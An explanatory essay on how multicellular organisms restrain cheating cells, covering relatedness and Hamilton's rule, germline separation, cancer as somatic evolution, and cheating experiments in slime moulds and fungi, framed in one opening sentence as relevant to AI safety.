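# How multicellular bodies prevent cheating: shared interests, enforcement and the lessons for AI safety

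## Cells, cheating and two ways of preventing it

A multicellular organism is a body of many cells that grow and reproduce as a unit. Animals, land plants, many fungi and several groups of seaweed are multicellular, and all descend from single-celled ancestors. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) counts at least seven independent origins of bodies with several specialised cell types, and *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) counts at least ten. Mutation keeps producing cells that multiply at the body's expense, and biologists offer two explanations of why bodies hold together despite this. One is that the cells of a body carry the same genes and so have little to gain from competing with each other. The other is that bodies have ways of stopping the cells that do compete. This comparison between shared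 interests and enforcement has since entered discussions of AI safety, where developers have to decide how much to rely on the dispositions that training gives a model and how much on monitoring it.

### What a body cell gives up

The cells that produce eggs and sperm make up an animal's germline. All its other cells, such as those in skin, liver, blood and bone, make up the soma and die with the body. A liver cell may have descendants for decades, but none of them will be part of the next generation. For this reason, Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, classes somatic cells as altruists. In this technical sense, an altruist has fewer offspring over its lifetime and thereby increases the number that another has, in this case the germline.

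The green alga *Volvox* has the same arrangement on a small scale. A colony has thousands of small cells that move it through the water with whip-like threads, and far fewer large cells that reproduce. Aktipis and colleagues describe mutants in which the small cells start out normally, then swell and turn into reproductive cells. Those cells can again leave descendants of their own, but the colony has lost some of the cells that move it.

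A mutant cell lineage that keeps dividing after its neighbours stop will soon outnumber them, and the damage to the body comes later. The puzzle is why such mutants don't routinely overrun bodies.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Explanations usually start with two papers by the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. The first, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), showed how natural selection could favour a trait that lowers its carrier's reproduction. A gene spreads when the number of its copies rises, whichever individuals carry them, so the spread of a gene for helping depends on how likely the recipient is to carry it too. Relatedness, written *r*, measures the degree to which two individuals share genes beyond the population average. It is 1 between clones, 0.5 between full siblings in ordinary sexual species, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0.125 between first cousins.

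Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* offspring and brings the recipient *b* additional ones. The gene for helping loses copies in proportion to *c* and gains them in proportion to *b* times *r*. Selection therefore favours helping when

*rb* > *c*

which biologists call Hamilton's rule. In Hamilton's own illustration, an animal whose behaviour followed its genes strictly would give its life to save more than two brothers, or more than eight first cousins, but never for one brother alone. Between clones the hurdle is as low as it can be. Any surplus of benefit over cost is enough, and a transfer that costs exactly what it brings is neutral.

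A cell that could either stay in the group or leave and reproduce alone is related both to the siblings it would help and to the offspring it would have. Bourke therefore includes both relatedness values in the rule, under which selection favors staying when *b* times relatedness to siblings exceeds *c* times relatedness to offspring. In a clone, both values equal 1 and cancel out, so selection favors staying if the cell's work in the group produces more copies than its own reproduction would.

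The answer to that question depends on *b* and *c*, not on relatedness. Biologists have long argued over this point in insects. *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, a reply by critics of Hamilton's approach, notes that thousands of insect species feed their young in the same way and have the same relatedness between mother and offspring, yet only a few have evolved colonies with a worker caste, so relatedness can't explain the difference. This is a fair objection to anyone who leaves out *b* and *c*, but it doesn't refute Hamilton's rule. It also applies to cells, since many microbes live among their own clones without ever forming a body.

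In the second paper, Hamilton predicted that clones should show "the highest degree of mutual altruism" and no competition that harms the whole. He thought the cells of multicellular bodies fit this prediction well enough, but free-living asexual organisms seemed to compete about as hard as sexual ones. He suspected that some of them had sex that nobody had yet observed, and he offered mutation as the other explanation.

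Mutation reduces relatedness very slowly, because each cell division carries only a small chance of a copying error. Hamilton calculated that, with one error per gene in every 100,000 divisions, two lines of a clone would need tens of thousands of generations to become as distantly related as full siblings. A *Volvox* colony of 10,000 cells takes about 14 generations to grow, so its cells are still effectively clones.

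But a mutation that makes a cell selfish also gives that cell an advantage at once. No other cell has the new version of the gene, so the mutant's relatedness to every other cell at that gene is zero. Their average relatedness can be close to 1 even so, because two human cells may match at some 20,000 genes and differ at one. If that one gene controls cell division, the match at the others does not remove the mutant's advantage.

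### Cancer as evolution inside the body

A somatic mutation is a change in a body cell's DNA that passes to the cell's daughter cells but not to the organism's children. Natural selection needs only heritable differences that affect reproduction, so it operates among the cells of a body as it does among animals. A mutation that speeds up division or blocks cell death makes its lineage more common. Further mutations arise within the enlarged lineage, and some speed its growth again. Biologists call this process somatic evolution. It leads to cancer when the growth invades surrounding tissue or spreads to distant parts of the body.

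Selection thus works on two levels, as the cooperation researcher Athena Aktipis stresses in *Principles of cooperation across systems* (2015). Selection among cells favours those that multiply fastest, while selection among organisms favours bodies that hold such cells back. Defences have the advantage because offspring inherit the ones that work, which can then improve over millions of years, whereas a tumour's adaptations normally vanish when the patient dies, and the next tumour in another body has to start from nothing. However, selection for defence is weak late in life. On Aktipis's account, bodies suppress cheating just strongly enough, and for just long enough, to reach reproductive age in working order. Cancer in old people is what one would expect from such defences and does not show that they are useless.

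### What cells do for one another, and how it breaks down

In this literature, a cell is "cheating" when it breaks the body's rules and increases its own reproduction at the body's expense. Aktipis and colleagues specified these rules by listing five kinds of cooperation that every complex body depends on, which they called the foundations of multicellularity. Maley and colleagues, including Aktipis, proposed a sixth ten years later.

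| Kind of cooperation | What cells normally do | The cheating that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of proliferation | Divide only when the body's signals allow it | Uncontrolled division |
| Controlled cell death | Die when damaged, infected or surplus | Survival of cells that should die |
| Division of labour | Specialise and do the work of their tissue | Loss of specialisation, disorganised masses of cells |
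| Resource allocation | Share oxygen and nutrients through vessels and other channels | Taking an outsized share, for instance by causing new blood vessels to grow |
| Upkeep of the extracellular environment | Build the protein scaffolding between cells and clear away waste | Destruction of the scaffolding, fouling of the surroundings |
| Staying in proximity (the 2025 proposal) | Remain attached to their own tissue | Invasion and metastasis, the spread to other organs |

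A single growth can break several of these rules at once. Some corals develop smooth white tumours that grow fast, lack the usual specialised cells, damage the coral's structure and contain extra canals for food. Affected corals reproduce less. In one Philippine survey, 39 per cent of the massive *Porites* corals had such tumours.

Aktipis and colleagues looked for cancer-like growths in every lineage of complex multicellular life. Wherever they found such growths, they also found excess cells and a loss of specialisation. They found resource cheating and damage to the extracellular environment only in animals and plants, though few people have looked for either in fungi or seaweeds. They mostly inferred the kind of cheating from how the growth looked, which doesn't show whether its cells divided too often or died too seldom. Bacteria, fungi or insects set off many of the plant and seaweed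 growths, and in brown algae it is unknown whether somatic mutations play any part. The survey is therefore good evidence that bodies break down in the same few ways, but weaker evidence that a mutant cell lineage benefited each time.

The sixth foundation partly tidies the scheme. In 2015 the group had classed invasion as damage to the extracellular environment, because invading cells break through the membrane beneath their tissue, but it fit poorly there. Staying put also limits how cells can respond to cheats. In Aktipis's computer simulations of cooperation, individuals that always cooperated did well against cheats as long as they could leave a partner who had cheated them, which a cell fixed in a tissue cannot do. Maley and colleagues conclude that bodies need ways to detect and deal with cheats on the spot, and suggest that this need probably led to the evolution of complex systems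 for removing them, including the immune system.

They also point out that single-celled organisms already slow their division when food runs short, and that some undergo a controlled death. Bodies added signals from the group that regulate these older behaviours for the group's benefit. A mutation in a gene behind one of these behaviours may harm the cell that carries it, because the gene is still useful to that cell. Some cheating therefore fails without either enforcement or relatedness, so a choice between those two explanations leaves out some cases.

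### Major transitions

The origin of multicellular bodies is one of the major transitions, evolutionary steps in which formerly independent individuals become parts of a new individual. Examples in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) include the union of two kinds of microbe in the first complex cell and the union of cells in multicellular organisms. Insect colonies with a permanent worker caste are another standard example. The longer list in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, taken from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, also includes the change from RNA to DNA and the rise of human societies, neither of which matters here.

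*A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) defines a transition as complete when the parts can replicate only within the whole and selection acts on the whole instead of on the parts. Taken literally, the second condition would exclude the human body, because selection among its cells never quite stops. More accurately, a body keeps this selection weak, and the selection ends when the body dies.

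The evolutionary biologist David Queller divided these alliances into two kinds in 1997, and a table in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* compares them. Fraternal alliances join similar members, such as the cells in a body or the insects in a colony. The members are relatives, which limits conflict, and some can give up reproduction in favour of others. Egalitarian alliances join unlike partners, each of which contributes something the other lacks. Neither partner gives up reproduction, and mutual dependence limits conflict instead of kinship. Aphids and the bacteria inside their cells, an example Wilmsen and Kost cite, form an egalitarian alliance.

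The human body contains both kinds of alliance. Its cells form a fraternal alliance, but each cell is the product of an egalitarian one between the ancestor of the nucleus and the ancestor of the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Bourke points out that the first bodies could begin without conflict among their cells only because evolution had already settled older conflicts inside the cell. For example, offspring usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which limits competition between different mitochondrial lineages.

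### Shared interests or enforcement

The shared-interests explanation starts from the fact that most bodies grow from one cell, a stage biologists call a single-cell bottleneck, so their cells start out as clones. Whatever is best for the genes of one cell is then also best for the body, and a cell has nothing to gain by reproducing in place of the germline. Comparisons across species strongly support this explanation. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that bodies whose cells can no longer live alone have evolved only in species that develop clonally, and never in species whose cells gather from different places to form a group. Clonal growth therefore seems necessary for such bodies, but it may not be enough to prevent cheating.

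According to the enforcement explanation, starting as a clone is not enough, and bodies last because they have evolved traits that restrain or remove selfish cells. Aktipis holds that every large cooperative system needs several overlapping layers of checks, even when its members are genetically identical. *Collective action in the fraternal transitions* supports enforcement with a different argument, which starts from the extreme redundancy of bodies and insect colonies and proposes coercion as the key to their cooperation. Redundancy is a problem under Hamilton's rule because if a million other cells do the same job, one more helper adds almost nothing to *b*, and *rb* can be less than *c* even when *r* is 1. Coercion can make up the difference by removing the advantage of being selfish.

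How much the two camps disagree depends on the stage of evolution. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma has argued that conflict, and the means of resolving it, played a minimal part in the origin of major transitions. Bourke agrees about the first bodies, which had few cells and therefore hardly any somatic mutations, but disagrees about what came next. Larger bodies need more cell divisions, which bring more mutations, and a cancer can kill a body even though the cancer dies with it. The stability of living species does not prove that conflict was never serious, since any lineage that conflict destroyed is no longer here to study. Bourke's reading seems the better one. Shared interests account well for how bodies began, and the case for enforcement grows stronger as bodies get larger.

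In what follows, "cheat" describes the effect a cell has and implies no intention. Aktipis and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean an evolved strategy either. Some biologists would rather describe cancer as a loss of communication between cells.

The other caution is that some mechanisms fit both explanations. The tumour suppressor gene *TP53* encodes p53, a protein that responds to signs of damage by halting cell division and starting repairs. If the repairs are not enough, the cell dies. In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, Aktipis counts tumour suppressor genes among "the cooperation police". But by Hamilton's rule, the same death is a clear case of altruism between clones, because the cell gives up its own possibly faulty lineage and protects a germline that carries nearly all its genes.

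Both descriptions can be right, because they concern different genes in the same cell. A new mutation that drives division has no copies in the germline, so it can spread only if the cell survives. *TP53* does have copies in the germline, and it spread because bodies with a working version left more offspring. Shared genes explain why a cell carries genes that can kill it, and enforcement describes what those genes do when the cell begins to cheat. How much of a body's cohesion is attributed to each source therefore depends on whether *TP53* is counted under shared interests or enforcement.

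## Why cells with the same genes have little to gain from cheating

Suppose a man has inherited a gene that makes liver cells multiply without limit. The fertilised egg he grew from had the gene, so every cell in his body has it, including the cells that make his sperm. The extra liver cells don't pass the gene on, because no child descends from a liver cell, and the damage to his liver leaves him with fewer children, so the gene dies out. Another version of the gene might make a liver cell move to the testes and produce sperm in place of the cells there, but this wouldn't spread the gene either, because the sperm it replaced were just as likely to carry it.

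This is the clonality argument, and it applies to every gene that was in the egg. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness (*r*) is 1 for every pair of cells, so a cell loses nothing by having one fewer descendant in the germline if a sister cell has one more as a result.

Cells of a clone can have the same interests even when some fare better than others. A body has to divide its resources between staying alive and reproducing. Bourke calls this a trade-off, because the division that is best for the genes in a skin cell is also best for the genes in an egg cell, although biologists sometimes describe it as a conflict between soma and germline. Clonal cells can even compete without being in conflict. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of mouse embryos, in which the precursors of eggs and sperm go through rounds of multiplication and selection and contribute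 unequally to the offspring. The losing cells have the same genes as the winners, so a contest that leaves the best cells in place benefits both.

### Why a family is different

The usual comparison is with an insect colony founded by one queen who mated with one male. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 both to her siblings and to any offspring she might have. (In ants, bees and wasps, the figure for siblings is an average of 0.75 for sisters and 0.25 for brothers, because males develop from unfertilised eggs.) Because the two values are equal, they cancel out of Hamilton's rule, as they do in a clone, where both are 1. A worker is therefore in the same position as a cell when it comes to whether to help.

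Bourke's objection is that a potential worker faces more than one decision, and that the match holds only for the decision to help.

| Decision | Clone | Family with one queen and one father |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave and breed | 1 against 1, no conflict | 0.5 to siblings against 0.5 to offspring, no conflict |
| Develop as a worker, or as a breeder | 1 against 1, no conflict | 0.5 to a larva's own offspring against 0.25 or 0.375 to a sister's, so the larva's interests differ from those of the adults |
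| Leave the queen in place, or replace her | 1 against 1, no conflict | An even exchange for the worker who takes over, but the queen gets grandoffspring (0.25) instead of offspring (0.5), and the other workers get nieces and nephews (0.25 or 0.375) instead of siblings (0.5) |

For a cell in a clone, it makes no genetic difference which cell becomes the egg. In a family, who breeds matters a good deal, and in some bees and wasps the workers kill their mother. Bourke notes that there is no equivalent case in bodies of the soma destroying the germline early and against the germline's interests. Being equally related to siblings and offspring is enough to make helping easy to evolve, but conflict disappears altogether only when every relatedness value in the group is the same.

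### How one cell restores the clone

Mutations arise in every body as it grows, and without the single-cell bottleneck, bodies would become more genetically mixed with each generation.

Suppose a mutation makes cells divide faster than their neighbours, and by the time the body reproduces asexually, one in ten of the cells that can start offspring carries it. If each offspring grows from a single cell, nine out of ten will have no mutant cells and one will have only mutant cells. The mutant cells in that body lose their advantage because they have no normal neighbours to outgrow. The body also suffers the full harm of cheating, because all of its cells cheat, and it has to compete with normal bodies.

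Now suppose each offspring starts from a clump of 100 cells taken at random. Nearly every clump will contain around ten mutants. The mutants keep outgrowing the other cells in each new body, and the bodies differ so little that selection between them has almost no effect.

If a fraction *p* of the founding cells are mutants, the total genetic variance among them is *p*(1 − *p*). When bodies start from clumps of *n* random cells, 1/*n* of this variance lies between bodies, where cheating is a disadvantage, and the rest lies within them, where it is an advantage. All of the variance is therefore between bodies when *n* is 1, but 99 per cent of it is within them when *n* is 100.

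Something close to this happens in men. Certain mutations make the stem cells of the testes more likely to multiply, so sperm with these mutations become more common as a man ages. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, sequenced 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75 and found 40 genes in which mutations had spread in this way. A follow-up by many of the same researchers, Neville, Neuser and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk*, estimated that 0.35 per cent of sperm carry a known mutation of this kind at age 30, and 2.0 per cent at age 60. The bottleneck doesn't stop these mutants from spreading inside the testes, but it does mean that a child conceived from such a sperm has the mutation in every cell. This can do serious harm, since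 most of the 40 genes are linked to developmental disorders or to a high risk of cancer. The harm isn't always severe, though. For four of the genes, mutations that cut the protein short are also unusually frequent in healthy people.

The bottleneck may not have evolved as a defence against cheats. Sex requires a one-cell stage anyway, because an egg and a sperm have to fuse. For asexual organisms, the model in *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* offers a simpler explanation. Shedding one cell at a time keeps the parent group as large as possible, and large groups often survive or reproduce better. Sometimes the bottleneck is a by-product of how a group grows. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* describes yeast cells that stay attached to their mothers and form branching clusters. When a branch breaks off, it may contain many cells, but they all descend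 from the one at its base, so the new cluster has still passed through a genetic bottleneck.

Not every animal goes through a bottleneck each generation, either. Howe and colleagues point out that most of the main animal groups include species that can bud or split in two. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, buds off new individuals every few days and only occasionally reproduces sexually. For decades, laboratories have kept strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* that reproduce only by splitting. These worms seem to function as well as the sexual strains, although asexual populations have more varied mitochondria. Even a rare bottleneck may be enough to clear out selfish lineages, or such lineages may take longer than a few decades to do visible harm. Biologists have hardly any measurements of selection among the cells of these animals, so it is hard to choose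 between the two explanations.

### What an early germline adds

The bottleneck deals with mutants that reach the germline, and separating the germline early keeps most mutants from reaching it. The embryo sets aside a few cells, and only their descendants can become eggs or sperm. A mutation in any other cell therefore dies with the body, however widely it has spread.

The germline takes four cell divisions to separate from the body's other cells in the roundworm *C. elegans*, about six and a half days in mice, and several weeks in humans. Experimenters have tested how strict this separation is by destroying the germline's founding cells in 16-cell sea urchin embryos and eight-cell roundworm embryos. The animals otherwise developed normally, but their gonads contained no eggs or sperm because no other cells could replace the destroyed ones.

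Mutations that occur before the germline separates from the soma can end up in both. Neville, Neuser and colleagues studied 127 fathers of children with developmental disorders and found that six had such a mutation, a harmful one, in 0.7 to 14.8 per cent of their sperm.

Separation does not stop a tumour from growing, because selection among cells acts only on present differences, so a lineage that will die with the body spreads just as fast as one that could outlive it. Separation does keep tumours from improving from one generation to the next. Howe and colleagues contrast these "short-sighted" cheats with the few cancers that pass from one animal to another, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams. These cancers have outlived their first host, and the dog cancer has evolved ways of avoiding new hosts' defences.

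The germline also mutates more slowly than the soma. In *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice*, Milholland, Dong and colleagues (2017) estimated that humans gain 3.3 mutations per 100 billion DNA bases per cell division in the germline and 266 in skin cells, about 80 times as many. The skin cells came from one six-year-old boy, but an error in counting divisions could not explain so wide a gap. Neville, Lawson and colleagues compared tissues from the same men and found a smaller gap in the same direction, with blood gaining 7.6 times as many substitutions per base per year as sperm.

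Bourke discusses a hypothesis that this difference helps explain the germline. If one cell lineage mutates less than the others, the others are on average more closely related to it than to each other, so selection should favour leaving reproduction to that lineage. The logic is sound, but the differences in relatedness are tiny, and it seems doubtful that they had much effect.

The biologist Leo Buss argued in the 1980s that early separation of the germline resulted directly from conflict among cells. Howe and colleagues think that conflict may have moved the separation earlier but probably did not start it, because the first animals had too few cells for many mutations to arise before they reproduced. Division of labour has other benefits. In the algae related to *Volvox*, a cell cannot swim and divide at the same time for long, so a colony with separate swimming and reproducing cells can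 do both at once. A strict, early germline is a useful safeguard, but a body does not require one. Vertebrates, molluscs, insects, roundworms and a few other groups have one, while many animals never separate a germline. Sponges, *Hydra* and flatworms keep stem cells throughout life that can make either body cells or eggs and sperm, and some starfish can regrow lost gonads.

### How growth erodes the clone

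Within a single lifetime, neither the bottleneck nor the germline keeps the cells of the soma genetically identical. Suppose one division in a million produces a daughter cell with a new mutation in a particular gene. A body of 1,000 cells takes 999 divisions to build, so about one such body in a thousand would have a new mutation in that gene. A body of 10 trillion cells takes about 10 trillion divisions, so about 10 million such mutations would arise in it on average.

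A mutant cell's descendants inherit its mutation, so more cells carry such a mutation than acquired one themselves. If all cells divide equally often, a little over 200 million carry one, which is still only about one cell in 46,000. Half of all divisions take place in the final doubling and a quarter in the one before, so three-quarters of the mutant lineages consist of one or two cells when growth stops. But in the rare case that a mutation happens early, the mutant cell's descendants can make up a large part of the body.

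One in a million is a realistic figure. At the rate Milholland and colleagues measured in skin cells, a gene with 1,500 bases of protein-coding sequence would mutate about four times per million divisions, and many of those mutations would have no effect. Other estimates are lower. *Measuring single cell divisions in human tissues from multi-region sequencing data* estimates 1.14 new mutations per division across the whole genome in healthy blood formation and 1.37 in the developing brain, or about 0.3 per million divisions for a gene of the same length. Mutations seem to be more frequent in the embryo's first few divisions. *Grave-to-cradle* estimates 3.8 per cell per division up to the four-cell stage of the human embryo and 1.2 afterwards, so the cells of a human body usually stop being genetically identical within the first day or two.

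Cells keep gaining mutations after the body has stopped growing. *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* (Pan, Maslov and Vijg, 2026) reports that B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, each have fewer than 500 single-letter DNA changes at birth and more than 3,000 in people aged 100. Cells lining the airways gain about 28 a year in non-smokers and 91 in smokers.

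A human cell has about 6 billion DNA letters, so two B cells with 3,000 changes each still match at roughly 99.9999 per cent of them. Yet the number of mutations in any one gene that controls division rises from practically none in an animal of 1,000 cells to millions in a human, and each new mutant is unrelated to its neighbours at that gene. Howe and colleagues use *Pseudomonas* bacteria in long-lasting lung infections to show how much a single gene can matter. The bacteria release molecules that collect iron for the whole group. Mutants that stop making these molecules are otherwise almost identical to their neighbours, but they spread quickly because they use the iron without putting resources into making the molecules.

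A single mutation rarely produces a cancer, so ten million mutations lead to far fewer than ten million tumours. The clonality argument still gets weaker as bodies grow and mutations accumulate.

### Did conflict play a part at the origin?

Boomsma's view that conflict played a minimal part in the origin of bodies rests on an argument that Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, set out and that Boomsma extended in a book in 2022. It has six steps:

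1. A major transition is irreversible. It takes place when helpers permanently lose the founders' way of reproducing, as when body cells can no longer enter the germline or insect workers can no longer mate.
2. Only closed groups go through such a transition. A closed group takes in no new genes after its founding, and groups were already closed, for unrelated reasons, before the transition began.
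3. The founders commit for life. In a body, an egg and a sperm fuse. In an insect colony, a male and female stay together, or a queen mates once and stores the sperm.
4. This commitment keeps a helper's relatedness to siblings equal to its relatedness to offspring for as long as the group lasts. The two terms cancel, and Hamilton's rule shrinks to *b* > *c*.
5. If *b* stays above *c* without interruption for a huge number of generations, helping becomes unconditional and the helpers become a permanent soma or worker caste.
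6. With relatedness equal throughout, there was no conflict over helping for any mechanism to resolve. Most policing and coercion evolved later, for example after some queens began to mate with several males.

This contradicts the older view in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001), which calls the evolution of genes that reduce conflict "a necessary prerequisite to the emergence of individuality". Boomsma and Gawne reply that high relatedness has to come first, and that gradual conflict reduction in groups of mixed origin has never produced a major transition.

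For bodies, Bourke accepts the conclusion, and the remaining disagreement is partly about when an origin ends. Boomsma and Gawne count the transition as complete once the soma can no longer revert, so later defences are elaborations. Bourke counts it as complete once the group is as unified as it will ever be, so most of those defences are part of the transition. Neither definition is wrong, but "elaboration" can make a defence sound optional, even though a large body may need defences that evolved late.

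Insects differ in that they have conflicts over who becomes a breeder, and Bourke also doubts that their colonies were closed from the start. In many solitary bees and wasps, females mate close to the nest, and nothing obvious would have stopped an early worker from mating with an outsider, staying, and later replacing her mother. Bumblebee workers still have the organ for storing sperm, and few ants have lost their ovaries, which suggests that workers became sterile gradually rather than in a single step. Bourke also doubts that outside conditions alone kept *b* above *c* for so many generations, since environments vary. Settling conflicts within colonies could have helped raise *b* by making the colonies larger and more productive.

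Worker ants, bees and wasps can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and Boomsma and Gawne infer that the first colonies with permanent castes needed the queen to police worker egg-laying effectively. At least for these insects, that is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that reducing conflict was not a necessary condition.

Recent models also loosen the requirement for lifetime monogamy, though perhaps only in theory. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that worker castes could evolve even when queens mate two or three times, if colonies grow fast enough. At the growth rate observed in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, however, they could evolve only if queens mate once. In *Eusociality through conflict dissolution*, mothers at first force their offspring to help, then evolve to specialise in laying eggs, which raises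 the benefit of helping until the offspring's interests match the mothers'. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, objects that a different model of maternal control describes situations that have not occurred in nature, because the ancestors of social bees, wasps and ants mated only once. The historical record supports him, but this debate concerns families. In a clone, relatedness is always 1, so the number of mates makes no difference.

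One part of Bourke's case does apply to bodies long after their origin. Boomsma and Gawne hold that the conflicts left inside an organism concern only how it distributes resources among its offspring, for instance between male and female functions, and never how it gathers food, maintains itself or defends itself against disease. Such conflicts would start only at sexual maturity and leave the organism intact. Bourke's counterexample is cancer. A tumour arises from a closed group's own cells and can severely damage the functions that are supposed to be free of conflict.

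## What happens when cells in a body are not genetically identical

If shared genes keep cells from cheating, cheats should spread when different lineages share a body and fail when every body is a clone. Biologists have tested this in organisms that form bodies by gathering or fusing, because experimenters can change how closely the cells are related. Humans and mice are poor subjects because each grows from a single egg.

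### Slime moulds in mixed company

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single amoebae that eat bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of amoebae crawl together and build a fruiting body, a thin stalk with a ball of spores on top. Between a fifth and a quarter of the cells die to make the stalk, which helps the spores to disperse. A lineage cheats if it puts less than its share of cells into the stalk and more into the spores. Some cheats can still build a fruiting body by themselves. Others, which biologists call obligate cheats, have lost this ability and produce spores only when they join amoebae that still have it.

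Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues bred such cheats in an experiment published in 2011. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues sequenced the DNA of the evolved amoebae and describe the experiment's design in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023). Kuzdzal-Fick's team started 24 lines from one clone and took each through 31 rounds of growth and fruiting, about 290 cell generations. After every round they mixed the spores thoroughly and plated a million of them. Any new mutant therefore ended up among cells without its mutation, which kept relatedness at the mutated gene low.

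By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the team mixed the two. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer build fruiting bodies alone, and in the worst line 69 per cent could not. Mixtures with more of these clones produced fewer spores.

The amoebae might have lost the ability to fruit for some other reason, such as adaptation to growth in the laboratory. Walker and colleagues checked this with nine lines that they moved to fresh plates every 48 hours, before the amoebae had time to gather. After 30 rounds, they found no clone that had lost fruiting completely, and only about 3 per cent made misshapen fruiting bodies. The comparison is imperfect because these lines came from wild strains, not the original laboratory clone. Still, the result suggests that selection favoured the loss during the social stage, when cheating is an advantage.

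Obligate cheats seem to be absent or very rare in nature. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, collected wild fruiting bodies, mostly from deer dung, and identified the clones in 75 of them. In 69, all the sampled spores belonged to one clone, and average relatedness was about 0.98. They also tested a laboratory mutant that makes few or no spores alone but outcompetes normal amoebae in mixtures, and calculated that it could invade a population only at relatedness below about 0.25. None of the 3,316 spores they grew from 95 wild fruiting bodies showed a comparable defect.

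Such a cheat can spread only if it loses few spores when alone. Suppose a quarter of normal cells die in the stalk, while a mutant in a mixed fruiting body turns all its cells into spores. The mutant makes a third more spores than normal there. But if only 8 per cent of its fruiting bodies are mixed, its average gain is less than 3 per cent, and losing about 3 per cent of its spores in the other 92 per cent cancels that gain. Gilbert and colleagues, who allowed for uncertainty about how common mixtures are, estimated that a cheat could lose at most about 17 per cent and still spread. A cheat that does no harm when alone could still spread, but it is the least dangerous kind.

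### Would a single-cell start be enough for a whale?

The 2011 team also tested how often obligate cheats arise by growing 90 lines of amoebae for nearly a thousand generations, repeatedly restarting each line from one amoeba picked at random (Washington University in St. Louis, *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, 2011). This removes most natural selection, so harmful mutations accumulate. None of the 90 lines lost the ability to fruit.

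Zero losses in roughly 90,000 generations imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below about one in 30,000 per generation. One amoeba needs fewer than 60 doublings to produce as many cells as a blue whale has. At that rate, at most about 0.2 per cent of those cells would be obligate cheats if the mutants grew no faster than the rest. The team itself calculated that amoebae could safely divide for 100 generations or more between single-cell bottlenecks, and concluded that cheats would not destroy even a whale-sized colony.

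This is good evidence that a bottleneck can stop obligate cheats from building up over generations of slime moulds, but much weaker evidence about whales. An obligate slime-mould cheat gains its advantage when the fruiting body forms, and the mutant that Gilbert and colleagues studied grew no faster than normal amoebae. A tumour cell, by contrast, gains its advantage while the body is growing or renewing itself, so its share of the body's cells can rise with every division.

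Growth can also affect cheating in slime moulds. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?* (2017), experimenters changed how amoebae grew and dispersed. As expected, high relatedness stopped cheats and low relatedness let them spread, but cheats increased most under a treatment designed to produce intermediate relatedness. Letting clones grow in patches raises relatedness but also gives faster-growing mutants an advantage.

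Relatedness can change which lineages survive even when none of them cheat. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild amoeba strains and kept 12 populations at a relatedness of about 0.82 and 12 at about 0.31. After ten rounds of growth and fruiting, the same strain dominated all the high-relatedness populations, while the same three strains persisted in all the low-relatedness ones. None of the three took more than its share of the spores when mixed with the five losing strains, and the two that persisted only at low relatedness didn't seem to do so by cheating the third. The difference probably arose while the amoebae were feeding. To show that low relatedness favors cheats, an experiment therefore has to test the supposed cheats directly, as well as compare high and low relatedness.

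### A fungus with and without fusion

Kuzdzal-Fick's team had no matching set of lines that evolved at high relatedness. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared evolution at high and low relatedness in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, which grows as a network of threads. When threads from two compatible colonies meet, they fuse, and nuclei can then travel through the joined network. The competitors are nuclei because the fungus has only weak divisions between its cells.

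The group started eight lines from a strain that fuses normally and eight from a mutant that cannot fuse. Twice a week they moved 1 per cent of the spores in each line to a fresh tube, at a density where neighbouring colonies touched. In the normal strain, all the young colonies merged into one, so a nucleus could benefit from growth that other nuclei had supported. In the mutant strain, each spore formed its own colony, and that colony's spore production depended on its own nuclei.

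After 31 transfers, or at least 205 generations, spore production had fallen in all eight fusing lines, on average to a third of the ancestor's, but had not changed significantly in the lines that couldn't fuse. Every fusing line contained cheats that produced few spores alone, in one case about 64 times fewer than the ancestor, but increased their share when mixed with the ancestor. They did so mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore production, and much less by raising their own. Crosses between cheats and the ancestor gave half cheating and half normal offspring, as expected if a single mutation is responsible.

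The two sets of lines came from different strains, so they differed in more than the ability to fuse. To check whether fusion mattered, Bastiaans and colleagues made two of the cheats compete with a strain much like their ancestor but incompatible with them. The cheats lost their advantage, so fusion was probably its cause. Their poor growth alone should have made them lose to this strain, but they didn't. They may have lived partly on the contents of cells that died in failed fusions, or on enzymes that leaked from their neighbours.

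Three of the eight lines that couldn't fuse also contained types with low spore production, which became more common over another ten transfers. Nobody measured whether these types were cheats. If they were, colonies can exploit their neighbours in some ways even without exchanging nuclei.

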